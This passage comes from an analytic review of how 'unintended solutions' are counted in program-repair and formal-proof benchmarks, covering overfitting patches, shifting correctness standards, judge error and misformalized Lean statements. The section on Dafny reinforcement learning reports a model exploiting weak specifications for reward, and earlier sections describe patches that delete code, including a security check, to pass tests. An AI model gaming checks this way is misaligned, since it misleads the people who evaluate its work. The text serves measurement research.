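In the example these bounds are 12/180 and 112/180, or 7% and 62%. The bounds per task are 12/300 and 112/300, or 4% and 37%.

The bounds on the rate per accepted solution are much narrower if the developers report how many of the tool's patches were accepted on the missing tasks, even if nobody has judged those patches. That number replaces M in the formula. With 40 such patches, the bounds are 10% and 43%. Counting accepted patches only requires running the tests, so developers can often supply this number even when they don't have the resources for a manual review.

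The bounds also show how much missing data a trend can survive. Write r for the reported rate per accepted solution and m for the share of all accepted solutions that are missing from the report. The bounds are then r(1 − m) and r(1 − m) + m, so they are m apart. Suppose the old tool has a complete record with a rate of 30%, and the new tool has a reported rate of 15%. The new tool's full rate is certain to be lower only if

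m < (0.30 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15) = 17.6%.

With 80 reported patches, this allows at most 17 to be missing. The example is missing 40, so the missing project could account for the entire apparent improvement. If both tools have missing results, their ranges must not overlap, so even fewer patches can be missing.

jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, had accepted patches for 27 of the 224 bugs outside Closure, and 22 of those 27 bugs (81%) had no patch confirmed as correct. On the same four projects, 20 of the 48 accepted patches from SimFix, a later tool, were incorrect (42%), compared with 39% on all 357 bugs. If nothing is known about jGenProg's performance on the 133 Closure bugs, its rate on the full list could be anywhere from 14% to 97%, which is too wide a range to show whether SimFix did better.

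Durieux and Martinez's later experiment narrows this range. jGenProg would need 29 accepted patches for Closure, all of them correct, for its full rate to be as low as SimFix's. When they ran jGenProg on all 395 bugs, it found accepted patches for only 31. The time limits differed and the tool searches at random, so the two runs are not identical, but 29 correct patches for Closure alone are very unlikely. The fall in the rate is therefore probably not due to Closure being left out. It could still be due to the time limits, since SimFix had five hours per bug and jGenProg three, or to different people judging the patches.

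These bounds cover tasks that are missing for a known tool. If a team never submits its tool to a leaderboard, the formula has no inputs, and the tool's rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. A trend on a voluntary leaderboard therefore applies only to the tools submitted to it.

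## Shifting standards of correctness

The people who judged jGenProg's and SimFix's patches may also have applied different rules, because the meaning of "correct" has changed several times in program repair. At first, researchers counted any patch that passed the tests as a repair. Later, they compared passing patches with the developer's fix, usually by reading both. Some have run independent tests or checked patches against formal specifications, and others have asked a language model to judge them. The same patch can therefore count as correct under one standard and as an unintended solution under another.

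### When passing the tests was enough

Liu and colleagues trace the first standard to the 2009 method that became GenProg. That standard lost credibility in 2015, when two studies examined what the accepted patches did. Smith and colleagues ran an experiment with a second test suite. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the published patches of GenProg; RSRepair, which uses random search instead of genetic search; and AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent candidates.

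All of these patches had supposedly passed their tests. Most had not:

| Tool | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a patch that passes | Defects with a correct patch | Patches examined | Patches that pass | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

(GenProg and AE attempted 105 defects and RSRepair 24. For RSRepair, Qi and colleagues examined only the first five patches per defect.)

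The error was in the scripts that ran the tests. The test script for the PHP interpreter was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the interpreter it had just patched, then read only a part of the exit status that stays at zero after a crash. A patch that made the interpreter crash while running the script therefore counted as a success. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked that the program had exited normally but not that its output was correct. When Qi and colleagues compared the outputs, 138 of GenProg's 167 PHP patches and 137 of its 155 libtiff patches failed.

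Patches that passed the tests were also checked for correctness, and every negative verdict was backed by a new test that the patch failed. Most of the passing patches amounted to deleting code: 104 of 110 for GenProg, 37 of 44 for RSRepair and 22 of 27 for AE. In one libtiff defect, a check for integer overflow was coded incorrectly. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that a remote attacker could use to run code.

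Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to find out how much the more elaborate searches had added. It deletes a statement, inserts an early return or makes a condition always true or always false. Kali had fewer than 1,700 candidates to try for each defect and usually found its patches in tens of minutes. It produced accepted patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3, as many as AE and more than GenProg.

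The faulty scripts distorted the tools' apparent strength as well as their apparent correctness. GenProg and AE appeared to patch 55 and 54 defects, but the corrected counts are 18 and 27. None of the accepted patches were correct for 16 of GenProg's 18 defects and 24 of AE's 27, or 89% for each tool. Kali's rate is also 89%. These numbers are small, and the faulty scripts may have ended some of GenProg's searches too early, but there is no evidence here that the stronger tool had a higher rate of unintended solutions.

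Qi and colleagues reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, using repaired scripts and extra tests that exposed the bad patches. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, GenProg produced none.

The 2012 paper's results, if accepted as reported, put GenProg's unintended-solution rate at zero. By Qi and colleagues' count, 95% of the GenProg patches that actually pass the tests are unintended solutions. A newer tool with a rate of 40% therefore looks much worse than GenProg under the 2012 standard but much better under Qi and colleagues' standard.

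### Matching the developer's fix

After 2015, the usual standard became equivalence in meaning, so a patch was correct if it made the program behave as the developer's fix did, even if the code was different. Requiring identical code would be simpler but too strict. Ye and colleagues collected 257 patches from 14 Java repair tools, all described as correct in the tools' own papers. Only 160 were identical to the developer's fix, apart from formatting and comments. The other 97 were called correct because someone had read both versions and judged them equivalent.

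Ye and colleagues generated tests from the developers' fixed programs and ran them on all 257 patches. Ten of the 97 were wrong, and the original authors agreed in every case. The errors came from six of the 14 tools, so no single team was responsible. Some were hard to see. The tool CapGen had inserted the right statement in a text-formatting function, but one or two lines too early, and the program ran out of memory on some inputs.

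Teams can also disagree about the same patch. Three tools generated an identical patch for a bug in the charting library JFreeChart. The Arja team called it correct, the DeepRepair team called it overfitting, and the jGenProg team could not decide. A panel of independent developers called it overfitting. After Ye and colleagues discussed it with the DeepRepair and jGenProg teams, they all agreed that it was correct. Until then, the same patch had counted as a success for Arja and a failure for DeepRepair.

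The panel came from a separate check of authors' labels. For *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), Le, Bao and colleagues recruited 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from eight tools. Five developers compared each patch with the original developer's fix and decided whether the two were equivalent. All five agreed on 118 patches (62%), and a majority agreed on 187.

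| Majority verdict | Authors: incorrect | Authors: correct | Authors: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (152 patches) | 133 | 10 | 9 |
| Correct (35 patches) | 2 | 33 | 0 |

The authors' labels show no evidence of leniency toward their own tools, although authors have an obvious reason to be lenient. Excluding undecided patches, they mislabeled 7% of the incorrect patches and 6% of the correct ones. They accepted ten incorrect patches and rejected only two correct ones, but there were far more incorrect patches to misjudge. These authors had published their labels, however, and Le, Bao and colleagues warn that unpublished labels may be worse.

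The panel could also be wrong. The researchers asked 11 developers who had disagreed with a majority to look again, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer. None of the panel had worked on the programs, so their majority verdict is a good but not definitive reference for what a program should do.

### Independent tests

Independent tests don't rely on a judge's opinion, but they find only the errors they trigger. Le, Bao and colleagues ran two test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, on the same 189 patches. DiffTGen exposed 27 of the 152 incorrect patches and Randoop exposed 31. Together they exposed 51, about a third. Of the 187 patches with a majority verdict, the developers judged 81% incorrect, the tools' authors judged at least 72% incorrect, and the generated tests exposed 27% as incorrect.

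The share of incorrect patches that a test generator catches also depends on the patches. With the same number of runs and the same time limit, DiffTGen caught 18% of the incorrect patches in Le, Bao and colleagues' sample and 38% in Ye and colleagues'. The tests that Ye and colleagues generated themselves caught 72% overall, but only 9 of 37 for the Closure compiler, whose complicated inputs are hard to generate, compared with 265 of 344 for the other projects. Adding Closure to a benchmark therefore changes how many incorrect patches the tests miss, as well as which bugs the tools attempt.

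These tests wrongly rejected six correct patches. One test set a negative numerical tolerance, which makes no sense. Another patch failed because its result differed from the developer's in the last decimal places. In two cases the developer's fix was imperfect.

Hidden tests written in advance avoid some of these problems, but researchers still have to choose which tests to grade with. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, studied tools that work out a repair with a constraint solver. They used small programs with two test suites each, one for the search and one for grading. On student programs, when an instructor's tests guided the search and automatically generated tests did the grading, 80% of the patches from CVC4 and 75% of those from Angelix failed the grading suite. When the suites swapped roles, 95% and 73% failed. A different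 choice of grading suite could therefore widen the gap between the two tools from 5 points to 22, although the swap also changed the patches themselves.

### Formal specifications

A formal specification covers all inputs instead of a sample. *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods* (Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues, 2021) tested seven repair tools on faulty versions of formally specified Java programs, each with exactly one inserted bug. An automatic verifier then checked the patches, and about 59% of them were correct.

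Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion with a similar standard. In *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, they ran four tools on student programs, wrote a specification for each task, and used the program Pex to search for inputs on which a patch violated the specification. The tools were much more likely to produce an incorrect patch than a correct one. Pex also found errors in patches that had passed hidden tests in earlier work.

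Using the same type of standard does not make the two studies' rates comparable, because their programs, tests and tools differed. A clean result also means different things in the two studies. A verifier that succeeds has proved that the patch meets its specification, while Pex may only have failed to find a counterexample. Most real software has no formal specification, and *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* argues that some overfitting is then unavoidable, because tests can only partly define what is correct.

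### Automatic detectors and language-model judges

Researchers have also built detectors that try to recognise overfitting patches without seeing the developer's fix. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) tested these detectors on the mix of patches that repair tools produce in practice. Earlier evaluations had often pooled patches from unrelated experiments or added human-written ones to balance the numbers.

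Their first dataset contains 819 distinct patches from ten older tools, each of which had the same eight-hour limit. The second contains 170 from RepairLLaMA, a language model with extra training for repair. People had already labelled 690 of the 819 (84%) and 107 of the 170 (63%) as overfitting. Three of the detectors were:

| Detector | Method | Overfitting patches caught, older tools / RepairLLaMA | Correct patches kept, older tools / RepairLLaMA |
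|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Asks a language model for a verdict | 87% / 77% | 45% / 37% |
| Yang et al. | Scores how natural the code looks | 49% / 23% | 54% / 79% |
| Invalidator | Runs the program and checks its behaviour | 35% / 12% | 92% / 89% |

All three detectors caught a smaller share of the language model's bad patches than of the older tools'. Williams and colleagues suggest that the second detector did worse on the language model's patches because language models write natural-looking code even when it is wrong.

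The detectors were little help in finding a correct patch. Williams and colleagues compared them with picking patches at random until there was a 95% chance of having seen a correct one. On the older tools' patches, random picking required no more reading than using a detector for 71% to 96% of the bugs, depending on the detector. The language-model judge often rejected every correct patch for a bug. It runs on StarCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, so its results are weak evidence of how well today's strongest models would judge patches.

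### Published rates side by side

Introductions to papers on program repair often quote overfitting rates from several studies in a row. Ye and colleagues, for example, cite 92–98% for Qi and colleagues' three tools and 73–81% for the solver-based ones. Placed in a table with later results, the figures seem to show steady progress, with one setback:

| Rate | Study | What the rate counts | Standard |
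|---|---|---|---|
| 92–98% | Qi and colleagues (2015) | Defects with no correct patch, out of all defects attempted | Analysis against the developer's fix, with a failing test for each bad patch |
| 73–81% | Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) | Accepted patches for small C programs, averaged over four tools | Hidden tests |
| About 41% | Nilizadeh and colleagues (2021) | Patches from seven tools for specified Java programs | Formal verification |
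| 84% | Williams and colleagues (2026), ten older tools | Distinct accepted patches for Defects4J | Reading, earlier labels and extra tests |
| 63% | Williams and colleagues (2026), RepairLLaMA | Distinct accepted patches for Defects4J | Reading by the tool's authors |

Adding the 19.8% that *SWE-ABS* measured with new tests on 2025's coding agents would make the fall look even steeper.

But the rows measure different things. The 92–98% range matches the share of attempted defects without a correct patch: 22 of 24 for RSRepair, 102 of 105 for AE and 103 of 105 for GenProg. Those defects include many for which the tool found no patch. Among patches that pass the tests, 89% to 95% are incorrect, depending on the tool. The 73–81% range matches the averages for the two benchmarks in Le, Thung and colleagues' study, where the rates for individual tools range from 54% to nearly 90%.

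The 84% figure was published in 2026 but describes tools from before language models became dominant, so the order of publication doesn't match the order of the tools either. The last two rows are the closest to a fair comparison, since Williams and colleagues kept only RepairLLaMA's patches for bugs that the older tools had also attempted. Even so, one row pools ten tools that ran for eight hours, the other covers a single model that wrote about 20 candidates per bug, and different people labelled the two sets of patches. The gap is also wider when counted by bug. Of the 92 bugs that the older tools patched, 47 (51%) had no correct patch, compared with 8 of 50 (16%) for RepairLLaMA.

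### How a judge's errors change the measured rate

Two numbers describe how reliable a judge is, whether the judge is a person, a test suite or a model. Its sensitivity is the share of unintended solutions that it labels as unintended. Its specificity is the share of intended solutions that it labels as intended. The measured rate is then

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

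The first term counts the unintended solutions that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

Suppose an old and a new tool each have 1,000 accepted patches, 200 of them unintended, so the true rate is 20% for both. Researchers grade the old tool's patches with a few hidden tests that have a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.98. The tests catch 100 of the 200 unintended patches and wrongly reject 16 of the 800 good ones, for an observed rate of 11.6%. Careful readers with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 grade the new tool's patches. They catch 180 and wrongly reject 40, for an observed rate of 22%. The observed rate is almost twice as high for the new tool, even though the true rates are equal.

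False alarms matter more as tools improve. If the new tool produced no unintended patches, the careful readers would still report 5%. At a true rate of 5%, they would report about 9%, and more than half of the patches they rejected would be fine.

If the same judge grades both tools and is equally reliable on both, its errors shrink a difference but do not reverse it:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

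The hidden tests in the example would report a little under half of any real change, and the readers would report 85% of it.

Equal reliability is a strong assumption, as Williams and colleagues' detectors show. Putting their results into the formula, with the human labels as the true rates, gives the rates that each detector would report:

| Judge | Older tools | RepairLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 84% | 63% |
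| LLM4PatchCorrect | 82% | 72% |
| Yang et al. | 49% | 22% |
| Invalidator | 31% | 12% |

The language-model judge would show only half of the 21-point fall, while the naturalness-based detector would exaggerate it. A study that used Invalidator to judge the older tools and the language model to judge RepairLLaMA would report a rise from 31% to 72%.

### Recovering the true rate

When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, researchers can solve the formula for the true rate:

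true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This gives (0.116 − 0.02)/0.48 = 20% for the hidden tests and (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 20% for the careful readers, so the apparent doubling disappears.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity are estimates, and the corrected rate can depend heavily on them. In the study by Le, Bao and colleagues, the authors' labels had a sensitivity of 133/143, or 93%, and a specificity of 33/35, or 94%, again excluding undecided patches. With only 35 correct patches, the true specificity could plausibly lie anywhere between 81% and 99%. If judges like these reported a rate of 22% for a new tool, the corrected rate would be about 23% if their specificity were 99%, but 4% if it were 81%. When the true rate is low, a study needs a large sample of correct patches to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

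The correction is also unreliable for weak judges. On RepairLLaMA's patches, the language-model judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.14, so the formula divides by 0.14, and a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a seven-point error in the corrected rate. A corrected rate below zero means the assumed specificity is too low or the sample is too small.

Researchers can avoid some of this by having better judges re-examine a random sample of the patches that the cheap judge flagged and another of those it passed. If the cheap judge flags a share f, and closer examination finds that a share p of the flagged patches and a share m of the others are unintended, then

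true rate = f × p + (1 − f) × m.

With the careful readers' numbers, f is 22%, p is 82% and m is 2.6%, which again gives 20%. Each generation needs its own samples, because a judge that does well on one tool's patches may do badly on another's.

### Judging all generations together, blind

The best protection against a shift in standards is to have the same people judge the patches of every generation at the same time, without knowing which tool wrote them. Researchers first collect the accepted patches from all the tools, put them in one format, remove tool names and comments, and merge duplicates so that each distinct patch gets a single label. They then shuffle the patches and give each reviewer some from every generation, so that a reviewer who is strict, tired or gradually changing their mind about borderline cases affects old and new tools alike. Blinding also keeps reviewers from favouring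 their own tool or expecting better work from a newer one.

The reviewers need a written rule for what counts as unintended, including how to handle a patch that differs from the developer's fix in a way the bug report doesn't settle. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping uncertain verdicts in the results instead of forcing a decision. The rate can then be reported as a range, with the uncertain patches all counted as correct for the lower bound and all counted as wrong for the upper bound. Several people should judge each patch independently, and their rate of disagreement should be reported for each generation.

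Generated tests can help the reviewers. Five of the researchers whose labels Ye and colleagues corrected said they had overlooked or given too little thought to the inputs that exposed the errors. Showing reviewers such inputs should raise their sensitivity, and it need not lower their specificity much, because a person still decides whether a difference in behavior matters. Every generation's patches need the same testing effort, or the better-tested generation will look worse.

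Blinding is never perfect, because a reviewer may recognise a patch that merely deletes a statement as the work of an early tool and a tidy new helper function as a language model's. Asking reviewers to guess which generation of tool produced each patch shows how often they can tell. Even with blinding, subtle errors are harder to find than crude ones, so if newer tools make subtler errors, reviewers will miss more of them and the newer tools will look better than they are. The sample for closer examination helps to correct for this.

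Reassessing old patches takes a lot of labor. Le, Bao and colleagues needed 35 developers, for up to an hour each, to get five opinions on each of 189 patches. The old patches must also still be available. Qi and colleagues could re-examine GenProg, RSRepair and AE because the tools' developers had published their patches, and in GenProg's case the test scripts as well. They wanted to include a fourth tool, PAR, but could not obtain its patches despite repeated requests.

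## Defective and revised formal statements

A theorem prover's kernel checks every step of a proof in the same way for everyone, which seems to avoid the problem of unreliable judges. However, the kernel cannot detect a misformalization, so a valid proof may still be an unintended solution. Benchmark maintainers keep finding and correcting misformalized statements, so two generations of provers may have worked on different statements under the same benchmark name.

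### Weak, unprovable and vacuous statements

A weak formal statement requires less than the original problem does. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, which corrects the miniF2F benchmark of competition problems, contains a simple example. In one problem, the infinitely nested root √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) equals 9, and the task is to show that x is 72. The original formal statement required only a proof that 9 = √(x + 9), so a prover could succeed without solving for x.

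An unprovable statement is usually false as written. In another miniF2F problem, the cube root of r plus its reciprocal equals 3, and the task is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. This is true for ordinary cube roots, but in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, a negative number r raised to the power 1/3 gives half the ordinary cube root of −r. The hypothesis therefore also holds when r is about −143.6, which makes r³ + 1/r³ about minus three million.

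A vacuous statement has hypotheses that contradict each other, like the 2001 Olympiad problem with the natural-number subtraction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes another from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an endless repeating word whose shortest period is N letters. The formal version had the hypothesis that no number below N is a period, but did not exclude zero. Shifting a word by zero places always leaves it unchanged, so no word could satisfy the hypothesis. The maintainers have since corrected it.

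Weak and vacuous statements raise a prover's score and add unintended solutions. Unprovable statements lower the score. They add no unintended solutions, but they can raise the share of accepted proofs that are unintended, because they remove intended proofs the prover might have found.

A short calculation shows what to expect as provers improve. Let w be the share of statements that are weak or vacuous, and b the share that are unprovable. If a prover proves a share q of the weak and vacuous statements and a share p of the sound ones, then

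unintended proofs per task = wq,

unintended proofs per accepted proof = wq / (wq + (1 − w − b)p).

For a perfect prover, q and p are both 1, so the rate is w per task and w/(1 − b) per accepted proof, and both depend only on the benchmark. A less capable prover has a lower rate per task. Its rate per accepted proof is usually higher, because weak statements tend to be easier to prove than sound ones. As provers get stronger, the rate per task should therefore rise and the rate per accepted proof should fall towards w/(1 − b), even if no prover searches for flaws.

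### An audit of five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote automatic checkers for common mistakes and ran them on 13 variants of five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Many of the mistakes arise because Lean gives every operation a value. For example, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does the square root of a negative number. When a checker finds a division, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor can't be zero, and issues a warning if it fails. Other checkers try small numbers as counterexamples or look for a contradiction among the hypotheses.

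The checkers issued 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they also certified the defect mechanically, for instance with a counterexample. Neither figure is an error rate, because some warnings are harmless and the variants overlap, with several being copies or subsets of the same benchmark. The researchers labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 42 were real problems. Half of the 398 certified defects come from ProverBench's use of axioms, which concerns acceptance rules more than translation. The checkers also miss most weak statements, because detecting that a statement leaves out half of a problem requires understanding the problem.

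To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified defects and ran two provers on both versions. The original statements were unprovable, so both provers scored 0 out of 20. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B proved 2. The effect was small because at least 15 of the 20 problems were too hard for both provers even when stated correctly. On ProofNet, scores instead fell when the researchers switched to a version that repairs its weak statements.

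### The revision of miniF2F

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* has enough detail to calculate unintended-solution rates for five provers on the same problems. The researchers corrected more than 300 of the benchmark's 488 Lean statements, along with many of the problem texts. In one of their two new versions, miniF2F-v2s, the text and the formal statement match exactly, and both include the answer to be proved. (The other, v2c, restores the original competition tasks, so a prover often has to find the answer as well.)

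They also tested a complete pipeline that starts from the problem's text. A language model trained for the purpose, the Kimina translator, wrote up to 128 Lean versions of each problem. Each prover then had 32 attempts at the chosen translation. The researchers scored the results twice, first giving credit for every valid proof and then giving none when the statement was "excessively simplified" compared with the original problem. The difference between the two scores is the rate of unintended proofs per task. Dividing it by the first score gives the rate per accepted proof. The paper reports neither rate, so the last two columns below are calculated from its scores on the 244 test problems:

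| Prover | All valid proofs | Without oversimplified statements | Unintended, per task | Unintended, per accepted proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 42.2% | 24.2% | 18.0% | 42.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.0% | 27.9% | 20.1% | 41.9% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 60.2% | 35.2% | 25.0% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 69.7% | 40.2% | 29.5% | 42.3% |
| Goedel-V2-7B | 77.5% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 36.5% |

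The trend in the unintended-solution rate again depends on the denominator. The rate per task rises from 18% for the weakest prover to 28% for the strongest, which looks like a dose-response relation. However, the rate per accepted proof stays near 42% for four provers and then drops to 37%.

The final drop may not mean much. On the benchmark's 244 validation problems, the same calculation gives 27% per accepted proof for the weakest prover and 30% for the strongest. With a different translator, Herald, the rate falls from 37% to 32% on the test problems and stays between 26% and 29% on the validation problems. The rate per task is higher for the strongest prover than for the weakest in all four combinations of translator and problem set.

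These errors came from the translator and the dataset, not the provers, since each prover received a finished statement and could only prove it or fail. The dataset seems to have contributed more. Human readers found a faithful Kimina translation for 90.6% of the original test problems, so at most 23 were mistranslated, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 72 oversimplified statements.

On miniF2F-v2s, with the same translator and provers, the unintended proofs nearly vanish:

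| Prover | All valid proofs | Without oversimplified statements | Unintended, per task | Unintended, per accepted proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 43.9% | 41.8% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 47.6% | 47.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 62.3% | 58.6% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 63.5% | 60.2% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| Goedel-V2-7B | 74.2% | 69.7% | 4.5% | 6.1% |

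The unintended-solution rate per accepted proof is 43% for the oldest prover on the original benchmark and 6% for the newest prover on the revised one. Most of that difference comes from the revision, because the newest prover's rate on the original benchmark is 37%.

### The same provers without a translator

The researchers also ran the five provers directly on the benchmark's own formal statements, which removes the translator from the comparison. They had classed 45 of the 244 test statements as excessively simplified and 13 as unprovable. The provers, in the order of the tables, proved 21, 33, 33, 37 and 42 of the 45 simplified statements. The unintended rate per task doubles from 9% for the first prover to 17% for the last. The rate per accepted proof is 17% for the weakest prover and between 21% and 23% for the others.

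These figures are close to what the formula predicts. A perfect prover would have a rate per accepted proof of 45/231, or 19.5%. On the validation problems, the formula predicts 14.9%, and the five provers' rates lie between 15% and 17%. The rate per accepted proof therefore mostly reflects how many oversimplified statements the benchmark contains, and gives little information about the provers.

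The unintended-solution rates also depend on how much simplification counts as excessive. The researchers classed another 40 test statements as "simplified" but not excessively so, for example because the formal version added a helpful assumption. Counting proofs of those statements as unintended too would roughly double the rates, to between 40% and 44%.

A prover that finds an unintended proof may still be able to solve the real problem. After the researchers corrected the 45 oversimplified statements, Goedel-Prover-SFT's successes on them fell from 33 to 13, while those of its successor, Goedel-V2, fell only from 42 to 36. The newer prover benefited from the flaws about as often as the older one but relied on them much less. This supports the view that stronger tools depend less on gaps in the checker, although the rate on the original statements doesn't show it.

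Corrections can also distort comparisons of prover strength. Goedel-V2 proved 82.0% of the original test statements and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 73.4%, a gap of 8.6 points. On the revised statements in v2s, they proved 74.2% and 68.1%, a gap of 6.1 points. Comparing Goedel-V2's revised score with DeepSeek-Prover-V2's original score would shrink the gap to 0.8 points.

### Model and human judgements of translations

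Someone has to decide whether a formal statement matches its problem, and researchers often leave this to a language model. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* compares a model's verdicts with those of human Lean experts. For the original test problems, the share with a translation judged correct was:

| Translator | Translations per problem | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
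| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The model judge was too strict with one translation per problem and too lenient with 128. The human judges read only the first translation that compiled. The researchers suspect that more translations give the model more chances to approve a wrong one. The same arithmetic applies to loophole proofs. A judge that approves one in fifty wrong translations would approve at least one out of 128 about 92% of the time.

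The bias is large enough to create a false trend. For the Kimina translator, human judges found no faithful translation for 12% of problems with one try and 9% with 128. The model judge's figures were 41.4% and 1.6%. If an older pipeline made one translation per problem and a newer one made 128, a study that relied on the model judge would report about a 25-fold drop in failures, while the human judges found only a small drop.

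### Different benchmarks under one name

A score "on miniF2F" can refer to several sets of statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used Lean variants: OpenAI's original release, a version from the *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* project, a Lean 4 port by Kaiyu Yang, one from the Kimina-Prover team and one from the company Harmonic. Papers often don't specify the variant.

No variant is consistently stricter than the others. A 1983 Olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and the condition for equality. Harmonic's version includes both parts, while several others omit the second. In another problem, the task is to find 2 ∗ 6, where a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ. Harmonic's version of this problem is weaker because it requires only a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

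Comparisons sometimes need to name the snapshot as well as the repository. Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified 13 defects in the November 2023 snapshot of Yang's port and 6 in a later one. They also certified 8 in miniF2F-v2s, including 3 counterexamples, although its makers report a formal proof for every statement. A vacuous statement can have a valid proof, but a statement with a counterexample can't, so either one of these results is wrong or the files changed between the studies.

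The problem also occurs outside Lean. Liu and colleagues found that most earlier work in the proof assistant Isabelle had kept using the *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* version, despite its known mistakes, so that results would stay comparable. They corrected typing errors and replaced natural numbers with integers where a proof might involve subtraction. They learned afterwards that another maintained version had already fixed most of the same errors. Their higher score on the corrected problems may be partly due to these changes as well as to the larger budget.

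### Weak specifications in verified code

Specifications for verified code have the same flaws, and training can teach a model to use them. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny programs by rewarding it when the verifier accepted its work. A program earned 1 point if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and nothing if it changed the specification or switched off the verifier. On 265 tasks held back from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. (Because of the partial credit, this means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified.)

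Tan then read the model's programs for the five held-back tasks that the training run had logged. In one, about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model wrote an incorrect program that returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. The farm program gives correct results and is unintended only because the model was supposed to write the calculation itself.

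Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise in reward came from such shortcuts. Tan then filtered all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark, using another language model's ratings of how faithful each specification was, how much of the answer it gave away and how hard the task was. This left 1,149 tasks. In a new training run on these, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. But the filter also removed tasks for being too easy, and the new run drew on more sources and used a different output format. The gap between 0.581 and 0.247 therefore doesn't measure the share of unintended programs in the first run.

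The experiment shows another way generations can differ. If developers train a new model with a verifier's rewards and many of the training specifications are weak, the model can learn to write trivial programs because they earn rewards. A higher unintended-solution rate would then reflect the model's training specifications as well as its strength.

### Erdős problem 124

Formal statements of unsolved problems can be wrong too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case from the Erdős problems database, a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had noticed that the formal statement of problem 124 was weaker than Erdős had intended until Aristotle, a prover developed by Harmonic, found a trivial proof of it without human help.

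This fits the expectation that stronger search finds more gaps, but a single case without a denominator can't establish a rate. It was also unusually easy to notice, because people recheck the statement when an open problem gets a very short proof, which they have less reason to do for an old competition problem.

Correcting weak formal statements biases later comparisons between provers. Once a prover has exposed a weak statement, maintainers can correct it, and the next prover works on the corrected version. Even if the next prover is just as likely to prove weak statements, it will have a lower unintended-solution rate because the benchmark contains fewer of them.

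### Fixed versions and complete reruns

The remedy is to run every prover on the same corrected statements. Researchers should report the exact benchmark snapshot and the Lean and Mathlib versions, since a statement's meaning depends on the library's definitions as well as its own text. They should also list any statements they changed themselves.

Regrading saved solutions works less well here than it does for software patches. A proof of a weak statement will often fail on the corrected one, as happened with the 2001 Olympiad problem, but that doesn't show the prover would have failed if given the corrected statement. Obtaining Goedel-V2's 36 successes on the 45 corrected statements required a new run.

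Running each prover on both the original and the revised statements shows how much of a change comes from the revision. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* did this for all five provers with equal numbers of attempts, although one prover used a newer version of Lean. If an old prover no longer runs, researchers can restrict the comparison to statements that the revision did not change. In miniF2F-v2, these are fewer than 190 of the 488 problems, and they exclude the flawed statements that produced most of the unintended proofs.

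Even a corrected benchmark needs some human checking. Reading the statement behind every accepted proof is the surest way to find the remaining weak statements, and a verdict on a statement applies to every prover that proved it. Statements that no prover has proved are also worth checking, because some may be false.

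## Proof-checker acceptance rules

Even when a formal statement is faithful, "Lean accepted the proof" can mean several things. Lean's front end reads the file, runs the tactics and assembles a complete proof, which it passes to the kernel. If the kernel finds no error, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the record of everything it has established so far. Research software often sends the file to Lean through a program called a REPL and counts the theorem as proved if the messages that come back contain no errors, without checking the environment.

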